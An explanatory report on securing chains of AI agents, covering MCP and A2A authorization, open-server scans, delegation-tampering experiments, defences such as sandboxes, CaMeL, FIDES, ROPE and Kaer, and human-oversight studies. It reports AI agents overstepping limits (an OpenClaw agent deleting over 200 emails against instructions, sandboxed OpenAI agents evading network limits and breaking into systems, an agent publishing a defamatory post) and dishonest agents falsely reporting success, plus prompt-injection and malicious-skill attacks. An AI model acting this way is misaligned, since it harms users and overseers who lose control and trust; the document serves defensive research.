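
A publisher can therefore follow the specification and still run a server that anyone can use. This is reasonable for a public weather service, but not for a server that runs commands.

The July revision tightened authorization between clients, servers and login services. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six refinements. One requires a client to check the login service's identity whenever the service includes it in a reply. Tabata stresses that none of them introduces a fundamentally new concept. The refinements also don't include a standard way to carry a user's authority through several services.

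One of the refinements fits poorly with least privilege. Under MCP, an agent that needs an additional scope is supposed to request it together with the scopes it requested before, so that other operations keep working. A token can therefore accumulate permissions over a long task, including some that the agent needed only once. The owner could avoid this by starting each task with a new token.

MCP servers on the user's own computer mostly fall outside these rules. They should take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. A server may also inherit settings meant for other programs, so giving it one key doesn't guarantee that it can read only that key.

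A2A leaves more of the problem to developers. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that A2A's published security guidance centres on encrypted web connections and OAuth, and that the protocol doesn't yet standardise structured chains of delegation. When one agent passes a task to another, it sends a new request in its own name. The receiving agent can check who sent it but may still have no evidence of what the original user allowed.

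Zou and colleagues propose building attenuation into the credentials. The developer signs the widest set of permissions an agent may ever have, and each later stage, down to the running agent, can only reduce it. A mistake in a company's access rules then could not give the agent more permissions than the earlier signatures allow. The paper presents a design and leaves detailed proofs and performance tests to later work.

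### Servers that anyone can command

For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched the internet for MCP servers and checked, among other things, whether they asked callers for credentials. He contacted running servers, whereas Kraishan's census had used registry records and source code. In four rounds between 15 and 24 July 2026, he found 640 servers and tested 414 of them in depth.

The 640 servers advertised 687 tools for running shell commands without asking for credentials. These servers accept commands from any caller, so an attacker who finds such a tool can use it without setting up a hostile web page or misleading a language model. Padilla identified the tools by their names and descriptions and sent at most harmless test commands. Some may have run commands only in a disposable sandbox, and others may not have worked as advertised.

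A server can offer many tools, so the figure doesn't mean that 687 servers were open. Padilla rated 41 of the 464 servers he found on 21 July, or about 9%, as critical. He describes these as servers with unauthenticated shell access.

His most prominent figure is that 91.8% of the 414 tested servers lacked OAuth. He sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but some used fixed tokens or other keys. In the 21 July round, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let callers use tools without any credential, which is a better measure of unauthenticated access.

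The scan is strong evidence that dangerous open servers exist, but neither percentage is a good estimate for all MCP servers. Padilla counted a server only if it completed MCP's opening exchange, so servers that required a login at that point were left out. He also examined only about 3% of the MCP servers on the public internet, based on an estimate he cites of more than 21,000.

Of the 464 servers that answered on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. Only nine of the 41 critical ones had disappeared, which suggests that the most dangerous servers were not just brief experiments. Padilla blames the protocol's history more than careless developers. MCP's designers started with programs on one computer, where the operating system controls access, and later added internet connections without requiring a login by default. He recommends that the standard development kits require OAuth unless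 the developer turns it off.

### An experiment with delegated authority

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests whether an agent at the end of an A2A chain can detect that someone has tampered with the authority it receives. In the test, a reimbursement client starts an artificial health insurance claim, a patient agent draws up the authorisation, a hospital agent validates the claim, and an insurance agent decides whether to pay.

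The researchers added three layers of protection to the basic protocol:

1. Each agent attaches signed information about itself, so that the next agent can identify its direct caller.
2. A record of the authorisation travels along the chain. It covers the maximum amount, the beneficiary, the insurance coverage, the treatment and the permitted action, as well as the path of delegation and an expiry time. A code computed with a secret key protects the record, and the agents that create or check such records share that key.
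3. Each agent signs every request it sends, including the attached authorisation record, with a private key of its own.

The last two layers also include one-time numbers, so that an attacker can't reuse an old request or an old authorisation. The researchers then tried 15 attacks:

| What the attacker changed | Attacks | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The identity of the sender | 1 | 1 |
| The text of the request or the information attached to it | 3 | 3 |
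| The amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment or permitted action | 5 | 5 |
| The delegation: an extra agent, a different destination or a wider scope | 3 | 2 |
| The timing: a reused request, a reused authorisation or an expired one | 3 | 3 |

In the attack that succeeded, Donno and colleagues expanded the permissions that the patient agent gave the hospital agent to include approving reimbursements. The program checked that the expected agents appeared in the correct order, but it didn't compare the permissions at one step with those at the next, so it had no test for attenuation. The researchers tried this attack on the path check alone, and an outsider without the secret key could not have used it against the whole system.

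The detection rate of 14 out of 15 is weak evidence of how the system would handle attacks that the researchers didn't try. They repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and the system rejected all 500 attempts. But the checks follow fixed rules, so the same attack should give the same result every time.

In a separate, more troubling test, the researchers assumed that the hospital agent was dishonest but held all its usual keys. It received an authorisation for at most 120 euros and changed the limit to 9,000. Because it had the shared key, it could compute a valid code for the altered record, and it signed the new request with its own private key. The request passed every check, including the insurance agent's.

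The cryptography did not fail, but a valid code proves only that someone with the shared key produced the record. It does not prove that the record still contains what the patient agent wrote. The design therefore protects the chain against outsiders but not against key holders. This is a serious weakness on an open platform, where a stranger may have published an agent in the middle of the chain.

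With all three layers of protection, the data grew from 513 to 3,870 bytes, and security processing took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network delays. A language model usually takes far longer to choose an action. The experiment used a fixed chain that every participant knew in advance. If an orchestrator chose its agents during the task, the insurance agent would have no expected path to compare with the one it received.

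### Delegation that the receiver can trace to its origin

Donno and colleagues conclude that stronger systems need origin-verifiable delegation, which lets the last agent check what the original grantor allowed without trusting the agents in between. In their example, the patient agent would sign the limit of 120 euros with a private key that no other agent has. The signed original would travel with the claim, and each agent would add its own signed statement of what it passed on. The insurance agent would accept the claim only if

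- the original signature is valid,
- each delegator has signed its own step,
- Scope(*i* + 1) ⊆ Scope(*i*) at every step, and
- the requested payment lies within the final scope.

The dishonest hospital agent could still write 9,000 euros in its own statement, but it couldn't change the signed limit of 120, so comparing the two would expose the increase. Checking the original signature alone would not be enough, because a valid signature on a small permission doesn't stop a later agent from claiming a larger one.

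Some existing credentials work in a similar way. Donno and colleagues mention macaroons, a 2014 design in which anyone who holds a credential can add restrictions before passing it on. The bicycle shop's owner could start with permission to send mail, restrict it to three addresses, and then add a limit of one message a week. The mail service would enforce all the restrictions, whichever agent presented the credential.

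These checks need permissions that a program can compare. A program can easily check that 9,000 is more than 120 or that a fourth address is not on a list, but it can't reliably determine whether "resolve the customer's complaint" includes a refund. A chain with vaguely worded permissions would therefore again depend on a language model's judgement.

Origin-verifiable delegation also can't detect abuse that stays within the permission's limits. The hospital agent could submit a false claim for 119 euros, and the mail tool's publisher could keep a copy of a report it was authorised to send. The original permission may also be wrong. If the agent that signs for the owner has already read a hostile page, it may sign a permission the attacker wanted, and that permission will pass every later check. The owner, or a program that has read no outside text, should therefore sign before the chain starts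 work.

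## Designs that limit the damage

Designs that limit the damage assume that a page or component in the chain will eventually turn hostile. Scanning, pinning and better-trained models make that less likely, but they don't limit what happens afterwards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should treat the language model as untrusted and put the rules in ordinary software outside it, which checks each action before it happens. An attacker can't get around these checks with persuasive text, although the software can have bugs and its rules can be wrong.

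Developers can restrict what a program can access, keep untrusted text from influencing which actions it takes, or track private data and stop it from leaving.

### Sandboxes

When a program in a sandbox tries to open a file, the operating system refuses unless the file is on a permitted list. Network requests go through a proxy, which forwards only those to permitted addresses. The proxy can also hold the account keys and add them to outgoing requests, so the program never receives them. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes several current tools, including nono, which controls access to files, the network and keys. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime restricts file and network access on the user's machine, and E2B provides isolated environments in the cloud.

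For the price report, the owner could run the page-reading skill's scripts in a sandbox with an empty folder, no keys, and connections only to the five competitors' websites. A malicious script could then no longer open the shop's tax records. But a skill also contains instructions, and the owner's agent, which runs outside the sandbox, could still follow them and open the records. To prevent this, the owner would have to load the skill into a separate agent that runs inside the sandbox.

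A sandbox limits what a program can reach, but not what the program does with that access. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the program send sensitive data in a plausible message. The program could also leak data through the five permitted websites by putting it in the address of a page it requests. In this case the data would go to a competitor, so the purchase costs should never enter the sandbox.

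Sandboxes and permission rules also fail when their designers overlook a way around them. Claude Code used to ask for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before running a simple network test. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an instruction hidden in a code file could get Claude Code to use that test to send out secret keys.

The paper also examines an incident at OpenAI that involved no outside attacker. Agents in separate sandboxes, with some of their model-level safeguards turned off, used a shared software package service to communicate with each other and get around the network restrictions. They then broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The restrictions had covered the agents' direct connections but not requests that the package service made for them. The paper attributes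 the failure to this incomplete coverage and argues against concluding that containment can't work, though it says complete coverage is difficult when many programs share large services.

### CaMeL and the price report

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. One plans the work and never receives untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text and has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on this idea. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that CaMeL's planning model writes a program from the user's request, and an interpreter then runs the program, records where each value came from and checks tool calls.

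For the price report, the planning model would see the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools. A simplified plan for one product might look like this:

```
for shop in competitors:
    address = search(shop, "brake pads")
    page    = fetch(address)
    price   = reader("price in euros", page, type=number)
    report.add(shop, price)
send_mail(to=colleagues, body=report)
```

The search agent's answer goes into `address`, which the planning model never sees. Before the page is fetched, the checker can require that the address belongs to the competitor. The reading model then receives the page, including any hidden passage, and has to return a number. If the passage contains an instruction to email the purchase costs to someone, the model can't follow it, because it has no mail tool and the plan contains no such step. Before the report goes out, the checker can confirm that the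 three addresses came from the owner and that nothing in the report depends on the purchase costs.

A false price of 3 euros would still end up in the report. A competitor could also influence which part of the plan runs. If the plan uses last week's price when a page shows none, the competitor can trigger that step by removing the price. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering", and their definition of control-flow integrity allows it.

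The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a finding that the interpreter can treat a value as trusted even when untrusted data indirectly determined it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* attributes part of the difficulty to Python, the language the plans are written in, and recommends a simpler language designed for security. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a check of the whole plan before it runs, and this check can cover rules about the order of actions as well as individual calls. CaMeLoT and CaMeL gave the same result on whether to block a plan in 59 of 75 cases.

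### How many tasks CaMeL completes

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these designs, has 97 tasks involving office work, travel, banking and messages on Slack. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on it with 629 attacks, and none succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, a rival design that lets the agent choose its actions one at a time, completed 59.

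CaMeL's loss may be smaller in other setups. SecureClaw's developers ran CaMeL's published code through an adapter, while Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss in earlier AgentDojo tests as comparatively modest. The setup matters because CaMeL's planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't specify the output format, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to get reasonable results. Results also depend on the model, since the five they tested completed between 23% and 89% of the AgentDojo tasks without any defence.

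They found that most failures came from settling on a plan too early. If a competitor moved its prices into a PDF file, a plan with no step for reading PDFs couldn't add one. Other failures were harder to notice. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the program that had called it continued as normal. In the price report, this could put last month's prices into this week's table.

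### Labels and FIDES

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries it along when the data moves or combines with other data. A label can list the people who may read the data. If *S*(*x*) is the set of permitted readers of *x*, then anything the agent makes from *x* and *y* has the permitted readers

*S*(*x*) ∩ *S*(*y*)

and a tool may send it to a group of recipients *R* only if

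*R* ⊆ *S*(*x*) ∩ *S*(*y*)

Suppose the owner and three colleagues may read the shop's price list, but only the owner may read the purchase costs. A report on profit margins uses both, so only the owner may read it. The rule stops the mail tool from sending the report to anyone else, even if a hostile page has misled every model in the chain. It also stops the owner from sharing it with the colleagues until the owner adds them as readers of the costs.

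A second kind of label marks data as trusted or untrusted. The agent may not take a consequential action, such as making a payment, if untrusted data influenced its choice of that action. This rule would block an ordinary agent from taking any such action after it reads its first web page, because everything it decides from then on counts as untrusted.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, which reduces this problem by hiding only untrusted results from the planning model. The model still sees trusted results, so it can adjust its plan. If the plan depends on information in the hidden text, a second model without tools can provide it in a restricted form, such as yes or no. The owner's rules may allow an action that depends on a yes-or-no answer, because an attacker can only flip that answer.

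The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They also added the same rules to an ordinary agent that didn't hide any data.

| Tasks completed without attacks | No rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| **Successful attacks in separate tests** | 152 | 0 | 0 |

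Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent that also follows the rules. But average task completion across the four groups of tasks fell from 84% without the rules to 50% with them.

Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling hidden data. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. A better model would still fail those tasks.

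Labels also tend to accumulate. Nobody can yet reliably tell which inputs influenced a language model's answer, so the answer has to inherit the restrictions of everything the model read. After enough steps, almost everything is labeled private and untrusted, and the labels no longer help separate safe actions from dangerous ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still considers controlling information flow essential, and judges that all eleven real attacks it examines involved a failure to do so.

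### Checking where a value came from

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its own sequence of actions and checks only the values that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. Before the task starts, a model that sees only trusted information decides where each of these values may come from. The permitted sources are the user's request, a source that the user named and the platform can authenticate, and the user's own protected records. When the agent attempts a consequential action, a program checks whether the value appears in a permitted source. If a competitor's page suggested a fourth address for the price report, the program would block the email however persuasive the page was.

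On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, 0.2–0.3% of attacks succeeded against agents using ROPE across four models, and these agents completed up to 84% as many tasks as undefended ones. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE, 46.7% without a defence, and 6.7–18.3% with three earlier defences. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so the differences between defences are more informative than the completion rates.

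One harmless task that ROPE blocked was paying an electricity bill. The user asked the agent to download the bill and follow its payment instructions, but the account number appeared only in the bill, where an attacker could have written a different one.

ROPE also let some attacks through. In one, the user asked the agent to send a summary of an article to a colleague, Alice, and an instruction planted in the article got the agent to send her a phishing link as well. The recipient passed the check because the user had named Alice, and ROPE doesn't restrict the text of a message. The shop owner's colleagues could receive a competitor's link in the same way.

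### New plans when an agent may be hostile

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that lie to the orchestrator. In its design, an agent that can't finish its job has to pick a reason, such as having used up its budget, from a fixed list. The planning model receives that reason but none of the agent's own words. It can then repair the plan with a fixed set of operations, such as giving the job to another agent, and a program checks that the new plan follows the user's policy.

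The evaluation compared Kaer with Magentic-One, which has no special defence, and ControlValve, which fixes the permitted hand-overs before the task starts. The benchmark has 14 tasks with obstacles that a plan can't anticipate. In the attack trials, the agent that reads files was malicious. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, then the share of attacks blocked.

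| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 91.4% / 35.0% | 78.6% / 47.8% | 84.3% / 50.1% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% / 69.8% | 34.3% / 80.4% | 54.3% / 78.7% |
| Kaer | 64.3% / 92.3% | 65.7% / 88.0% | 41.4% / 79.9% |

Kaer blocked the most attacks with every model, but with DeepSeek it completed the fewest tasks. The benchmark puts ControlValve at a disadvantage because every task requires a change of plan. It is also small, so a single task accounts for about 7% of the completion score.

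Kaer's planning model can miss useful information because it never reads what the agents write. Several tasks failed because an agent found where the data was but couldn't pass that on. Kaer was also vulnerable to an agent that did no work and reported success. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this attack succeeded in 34% of trials against Kaer and in none against Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every reply. Adding a language model to check the agents' results raised the share of attacks blocked from about 87% to 96.8% on two models. That check is less certain than Kaer's fixed rules because the results could mislead the model that reads them.

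### Three adversaries

The three kinds of design protect against different things, depending on who the adversary is.

| Design | Hostile web page | Malicious skill or tool | Dishonest agent in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Limits what a misled agent can reach, but not how it uses permitted access | Protects other files and keys if the owner sets the limits and the component runs inside | Protects the owner's computer, but can't control the agent's own server or detect false results |
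| Planning separate from reading | Stops the page from adding actions, but not from supplying false prices | Little protection if the planning model reads the skill as trusted | Works if the other agents treat its messages as data, but lets false results through |
| Information-flow control | Can stop private data from leaving, if the labels are right | Can stop leaks through channels it checks, but not through a server that already has the data | Can keep private data away from the agent, but can't follow data the agent has already received |

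An owner can combine all three designs. The page-reading skill could run in a sandbox without access to the purchase costs and return only numbers to a planned program, while a label check guards the mail tool. These measures would not reveal a false price or stop the mail tool's publisher from keeping a copy of the report.

### Malicious skills arrive as trusted instructions

The price report was easy to protect with CaMeL partly because the plan above left out the page-reading skill. A skill tells an agent how to do a job, so the planning model would normally read it before writing the plan. If a malicious skill contains an instruction to also send every report to an archive address, the planning model may include that step in the plan, and CaMeL would then carry it out.

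Most of the research systems assume that their tools, or the servers that provide them, are trustworthy. Ma and colleagues assume that no tools or tool descriptions are malicious. Costa and colleagues trust the tool descriptions and the agent's configuration, and Mallick and colleagues trust the MCP servers. These assumptions are reasonable for a company that writes its own tools, but not for someone who installs components from ClawHub.

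A sandbox doesn't have to understand a skill's instructions, so it is a better starting point. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes limiting each skill to the resources its author has declared. If req(*a*) is the access that action *a* needs and *D* is the declared set, the sandbox allows the action only if

req(*a*) ∈ *D*

On an open platform, the attacker writes both the skill and its declaration of access, so someone else has to decide whether the declared access is reasonable. Li and colleagues propose isolating skills more strictly when they declare less access, which would make skill authors list permissions they now leave unstated. According to *Beyond Maliciousness*, the skill standard's "allowed-tools" field is only an optional list of tools to approve in advance, and a skill may use others.

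A skill can carry out an attack without exceeding the permissions it declared, even when those permissions are reasonable. *SkillGuard* (2026) tested a system that holds skills to their declared permissions. The system missed an attack in which an email skill told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring", because forwarding needed the same permissions as ordinary sending. Another skill got the agent to replace politically sensitive words in a document, which took no more access than normal editing. *SkillGuard* suggests that permissions should name the websites or services a skill may contact. That could stop a skill from sending data to an unfamiliar server, but it wouldn't catch the altered document.

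*RuntimeTickets* (2026) assumes that the attacker has written every word of the skill. Before the task begins, the host program fixes what the agent must deliver, who should receive it and how much it may send. A proxy outside the attacker's control monitors every outgoing connection. The defence must stop a malicious skill's harmful effect and still let an otherwise similar harmless skill do its job, because without the second requirement a program that blocked every skill would get a perfect score.

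For the price report, the owner would limit the mail tool to one message a week to three fixed addresses before loading any skill. The tool would then block any message to the archive address. The skill could still report false prices. It could also send private data to a colleague who shouldn't have it, unless the rules also covered the report's content.

### What the platforms ship by default

The main platforms rely mostly on permissions and sandboxes. OpenClaw is the least restrictive. It runs a single trusted user's commands without approval and, as Franzen noted, doesn't necessarily isolate them by default, so an owner who installs it for the price report can't assume that a contributed skill runs in a sandbox.

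Claude Code requires more approvals. *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that users must give it permission to write files, but can only choose between allowing all writes and approving each change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that Claude Code combines permission rules with a model that assesses actions, and that its operating-system sandbox is optional. For an unattended job, the sandbox is more useful than approvals because nobody is there to approve each change.

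Managed services can be stricter. Anthropic's Claude API, for example, runs skills in a sandbox. But a sandbox doesn't provide CaMeL's fixed plan or FIDES's data labels. A company that needs those protections has to build them around the agent, and someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date.

### The cost of strict limits

People use agents because they can handle situations nobody planned for, and strict limits take away some of that ability. The case against the limits is strongest for the best models. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, few or no attacks succeeded against unprotected Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, while CaMeL lowered the share of professional tasks those two models completed by about 13 percentage points. Anyone who expected only attacks like these might reasonably do without CaMeL.

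That calculation changes when the agents themselves may be malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than either model, yet in tests by Mallick and colleagues, the unprotected system built on it blocked only 35% of a malicious agent's attacks. The two benchmarks are too different to compare directly, but a model that resists instructions on web pages can still be vulnerable to another agent in the same system. On an open platform, where strangers publish the agents, that weakness is a good reason to accept some loss of flexibility.

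The loss also depends heavily on the task. Ma and colleagues examined 411 harmless tasks across their models and benchmarks, and 215 failed. ROPE had blocked an action in only 96 of the failures, and most of the other failed tasks also failed without ROPE. In 83 of the 96, the agent needed a value that appeared only in text an attacker could have written, like the account number on the electricity bill.

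The price report needs few such values, because the owner already knows the five competitors and the three recipients. Strict limits would interfere more if the owner asked the agent to find a cheaper supplier and place an order, since the supplier's name would have to come from a stranger's website. The owner could first ask for a list of suppliers, without giving the agent access to the shop's money. After checking the list, the owner could name one supplier in a second request, and ROPE could accept that name as coming from the owner.

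## Human oversight and responsibility

Strict limits on a chain leave some decisions to a person, such as which supplier to trust, and can't catch a mistake that stays within them. To oversee the price report, the bicycle shop's owner needs to be able to see what the chain is doing, approve or refuse a step, stop the chain, and work out afterwards who was responsible for a failure. All of this is usually possible for someone supervising one program on one computer, but it is much harder when the components come from four publishers.

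### What chaining does to oversight

The owner can watch the orchestrator and the page-reading skill, which run on the shop's computer, but not the search agent or the mail tool's server. The companies that supply the language models can't see the whole chain either. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to tell which requests from customers' agents belong to the same session, so its researchers can examine a single tool call but can't reconstruct the sequence. If the four publishers used models from different companies, each company would have only some of the calls.

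The more steps a chain has, the more approvals it needs. Suppose the report covers 20 products at five competitors, and the owner has to approve every search, every page and the final email. The owner would get 201 prompts each Monday, which would take more than half an hour at ten seconds each. The email comes last, when the owner is probably paying the least attention. Its prompt might show three familiar addresses, but not that the analysis agent had opened the purchase costs a few steps earlier.

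The harm an agent does before someone stops it is roughly

harm = *r* × (*d* + *s*)

where *r* is the rate at which it does harm, *d* is the time it takes someone to notice and *s* is the time it takes to stop the agent. Chaining can raise all three. Several agents can work at once, and nobody may be watching a scheduled job. Ending the orchestrator also doesn't necessarily end the work it has handed to other publishers' servers. Under A2A, the owner's agent can ask another agent to cancel a task, but the other agent may reply that it can't.

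To find out who was responsible, an investigator needs records from every system that handled the task, but the owner's records end where the next publisher's system begins. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, point out that each agent in an A2A chain knows only its immediate caller. If each of four publishers independently had an 80% chance of keeping usable records, the chance that all four kept them would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

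### How people use approval prompts

Anthropic's February 2026 study covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the API that other companies use to access its models. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

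Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but they do so by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. The interruptions are fairly weak evidence of this. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The researchers acknowledge that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. And most Claude Code users are programmers who can watch it work, unlike a busy shop owner.

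The researchers also had Claude label 998,481 tool calls by other companies' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, which is an upper limit because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), although complex tasks presumably give people more to check. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

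Six months later, Anthropic published less favorable evidence about approvals. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone proves little, because most of the commands were probably harmless. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers did a coding job and were asked to approve the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

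The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, but they may have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. The shop owner might also find an unfamiliar email address easier to spot than a dangerous command. But someone who reaches the email after 200 other prompts would find it hard to notice a problem.

Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which a classifier judges each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic used this result to justify making auto mode the default on several paid plans from 14 August. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and it did not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the experiment, so the result does not show how well auto mode distinguishes harmful commands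 from harmless ones.

The experiment shows that human approval might add little to such a check. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them for approval, but 3% of permission requests. They may often have rejected a plan because they disliked the approach, not because it was unsafe. Still, the difference is a reason to ask about a whole task once instead of about every step. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports similar advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, to reserve human approval for high-impact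 or sensitive actions. Under that advice, the price report would probably need one prompt a week, for the email.

### What developers disclose

An owner choosing an agent needs to know which controls it offers. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, had a second person review every entry and gave the developers four weeks to send corrections. They received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

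| What the owner needs to do | Agents with a documented control | Agents without one |
|---|---|---|
| Know what the agent is doing | 10 show detailed traces of actions; 6 show summarised reasoning | 12 offer no usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits |
| Approve or refuse steps | 3 ask before sensitive operations such as file edits and commands; 4 browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments | 5 give users no easy way to intervene before the agent finishes |
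| Stop the agent | 20 have a pause or stop control | 4 act autonomously with no documented way to stop them |
| Identify the agent afterwards | 7 publish stable details by which websites can verify their requests | 21 have no documented practice of disclosing that they are AI |

The rows don't add up to 30 because the documentation was often unclear and some agents fit more than one description. Some business platforms could only stop all of a customer's agents at once, so an owner who wanted to halt a faulty price report would also have to halt every other agent.

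Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields on safety. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight of its safety fields. A control may exist even where its field is empty, because the researchers read documents and did not test the agents. Some developers have probably also added controls since then. The index covers finished products, mostly from large companies. Someone who publishes a single skill on ClawHub in their spare time is unlikely to document more than these companies do.

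### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main inbox. She told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had performed well for weeks on a less important test inbox. On her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue wrote that she "couldn't stop it from my phone" and had to run to the computer.

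The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry more cautiously records that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete the emails. The story rests mainly on Yue's own account, but a specialist in AI alignment would be unlikely to invent something so embarrassing.

Yue attributed the failure to the size of her real inbox, which led the program to shorten the conversation and lose her instruction to get her approval. That instruction existed only in the model's context. If the mail service had let the agent read messages but not delete them, losing the instruction would have done no harm. Weeks of success on a smaller inbox were also poor evidence of how the agent would handle the real one, because the smaller inbox may have been too small to cause the problem.

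A stop control should be separate from the agent for the same reason. A message asking the agent to stop works only if the model reads it and acts on it, while a switch that cuts off the agent's access to the mailbox doesn't depend on the model. ASD (2026) recommends ways to interrupt or halt agents and to review, audit and, where necessary, reverse what they do. To make actions reversible, a mail service could keep deleted messages for a month and hold outgoing ones for a few minutes.

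Yue's case involved one agent and one mailbox. There was no attacker, and no third-party skill is known to have contributed. With a chain of agents, she might have had to cut off access for several of them instead of running to one computer.

### Judging whole sequences of actions

Careful checks of each step can still miss harm that builds up over many steps. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates capacity on a mobile network. It gradually lowers the priority of emergency services, and each change passes its check. The network then fails to restore the emergency services' capacity within the required time, although nobody attacked it.

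Something similar could happen in the bicycle shop. Suppose the owner lets the chain adjust prices as well as report them, by at most 5% a week. Every weekly cut of 5% would pass, but after ten of them the price would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the original, which could be less than the shop paid. If *p₀* is the original price and *pₙ* the price after *n* changes, a rule for the whole sequence might be

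*pₙ* / *p₀* ≥ 0.9

This rule would allow two cuts of 5% and block the third.

Such a rule requires someone to write down what the whole task must and must not do, which owners rarely do. The program enforcing it must also keep a record of earlier steps, in this case from previous weeks, and get information from every agent that can affect the result. According to Lotfi and colleagues, most current safeguards check each action without this history. Some newer systems enforce handwritten rules about the order of actions, but only for single agents. Programs can also derive rules from written policies, but nobody can guarantee that those rules are complete or faithful to the policy.

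The argument for judging sequences of steps is convincing because the harm in these examples doesn't appear in any single step. Evidence that this would work well in practice is harder to find. Lotfi and colleagues set out a research agenda but report no measurements, and they note that most agent benchmarks include no concrete policy to test against.

The price rule is easy to enforce because every price change goes through the shop's own system. Enforcing a rule about where customers' data may go would require records from each publisher's server, in a form that a program could combine. Publishers would have to pay for those records and share details of their methods that A2A lets them keep private. The combined record would also be a valuable target for thieves.

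### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. The account, which appeared to belong to an OpenClaw agent, replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). The post accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and of rejecting the code only because an AI had written it.

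At first, nobody knew who ran the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that a man came forward later that month, still anonymously, and called the project a "social experiment". He apologised and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. He had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between several AI models.

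No one has confirmed this account. 404 Media calls the author an "alleged AI agent" and notes that much of the activity on Moltbook came from people pretending to be agents. This doubt matters a lot to anyone studying how agents behave, but less to the question of responsibility. Shambaugh needed the operator's name in either case, because the operator was responsible whether he wrote the post himself or let a program publish it unchecked.

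The virtual machine protected the operator's files but did not protect Shambaugh. Sandboxes generally protect the person who runs an agent. Protecting outsiders also requires limits on what the agent can publish or send.

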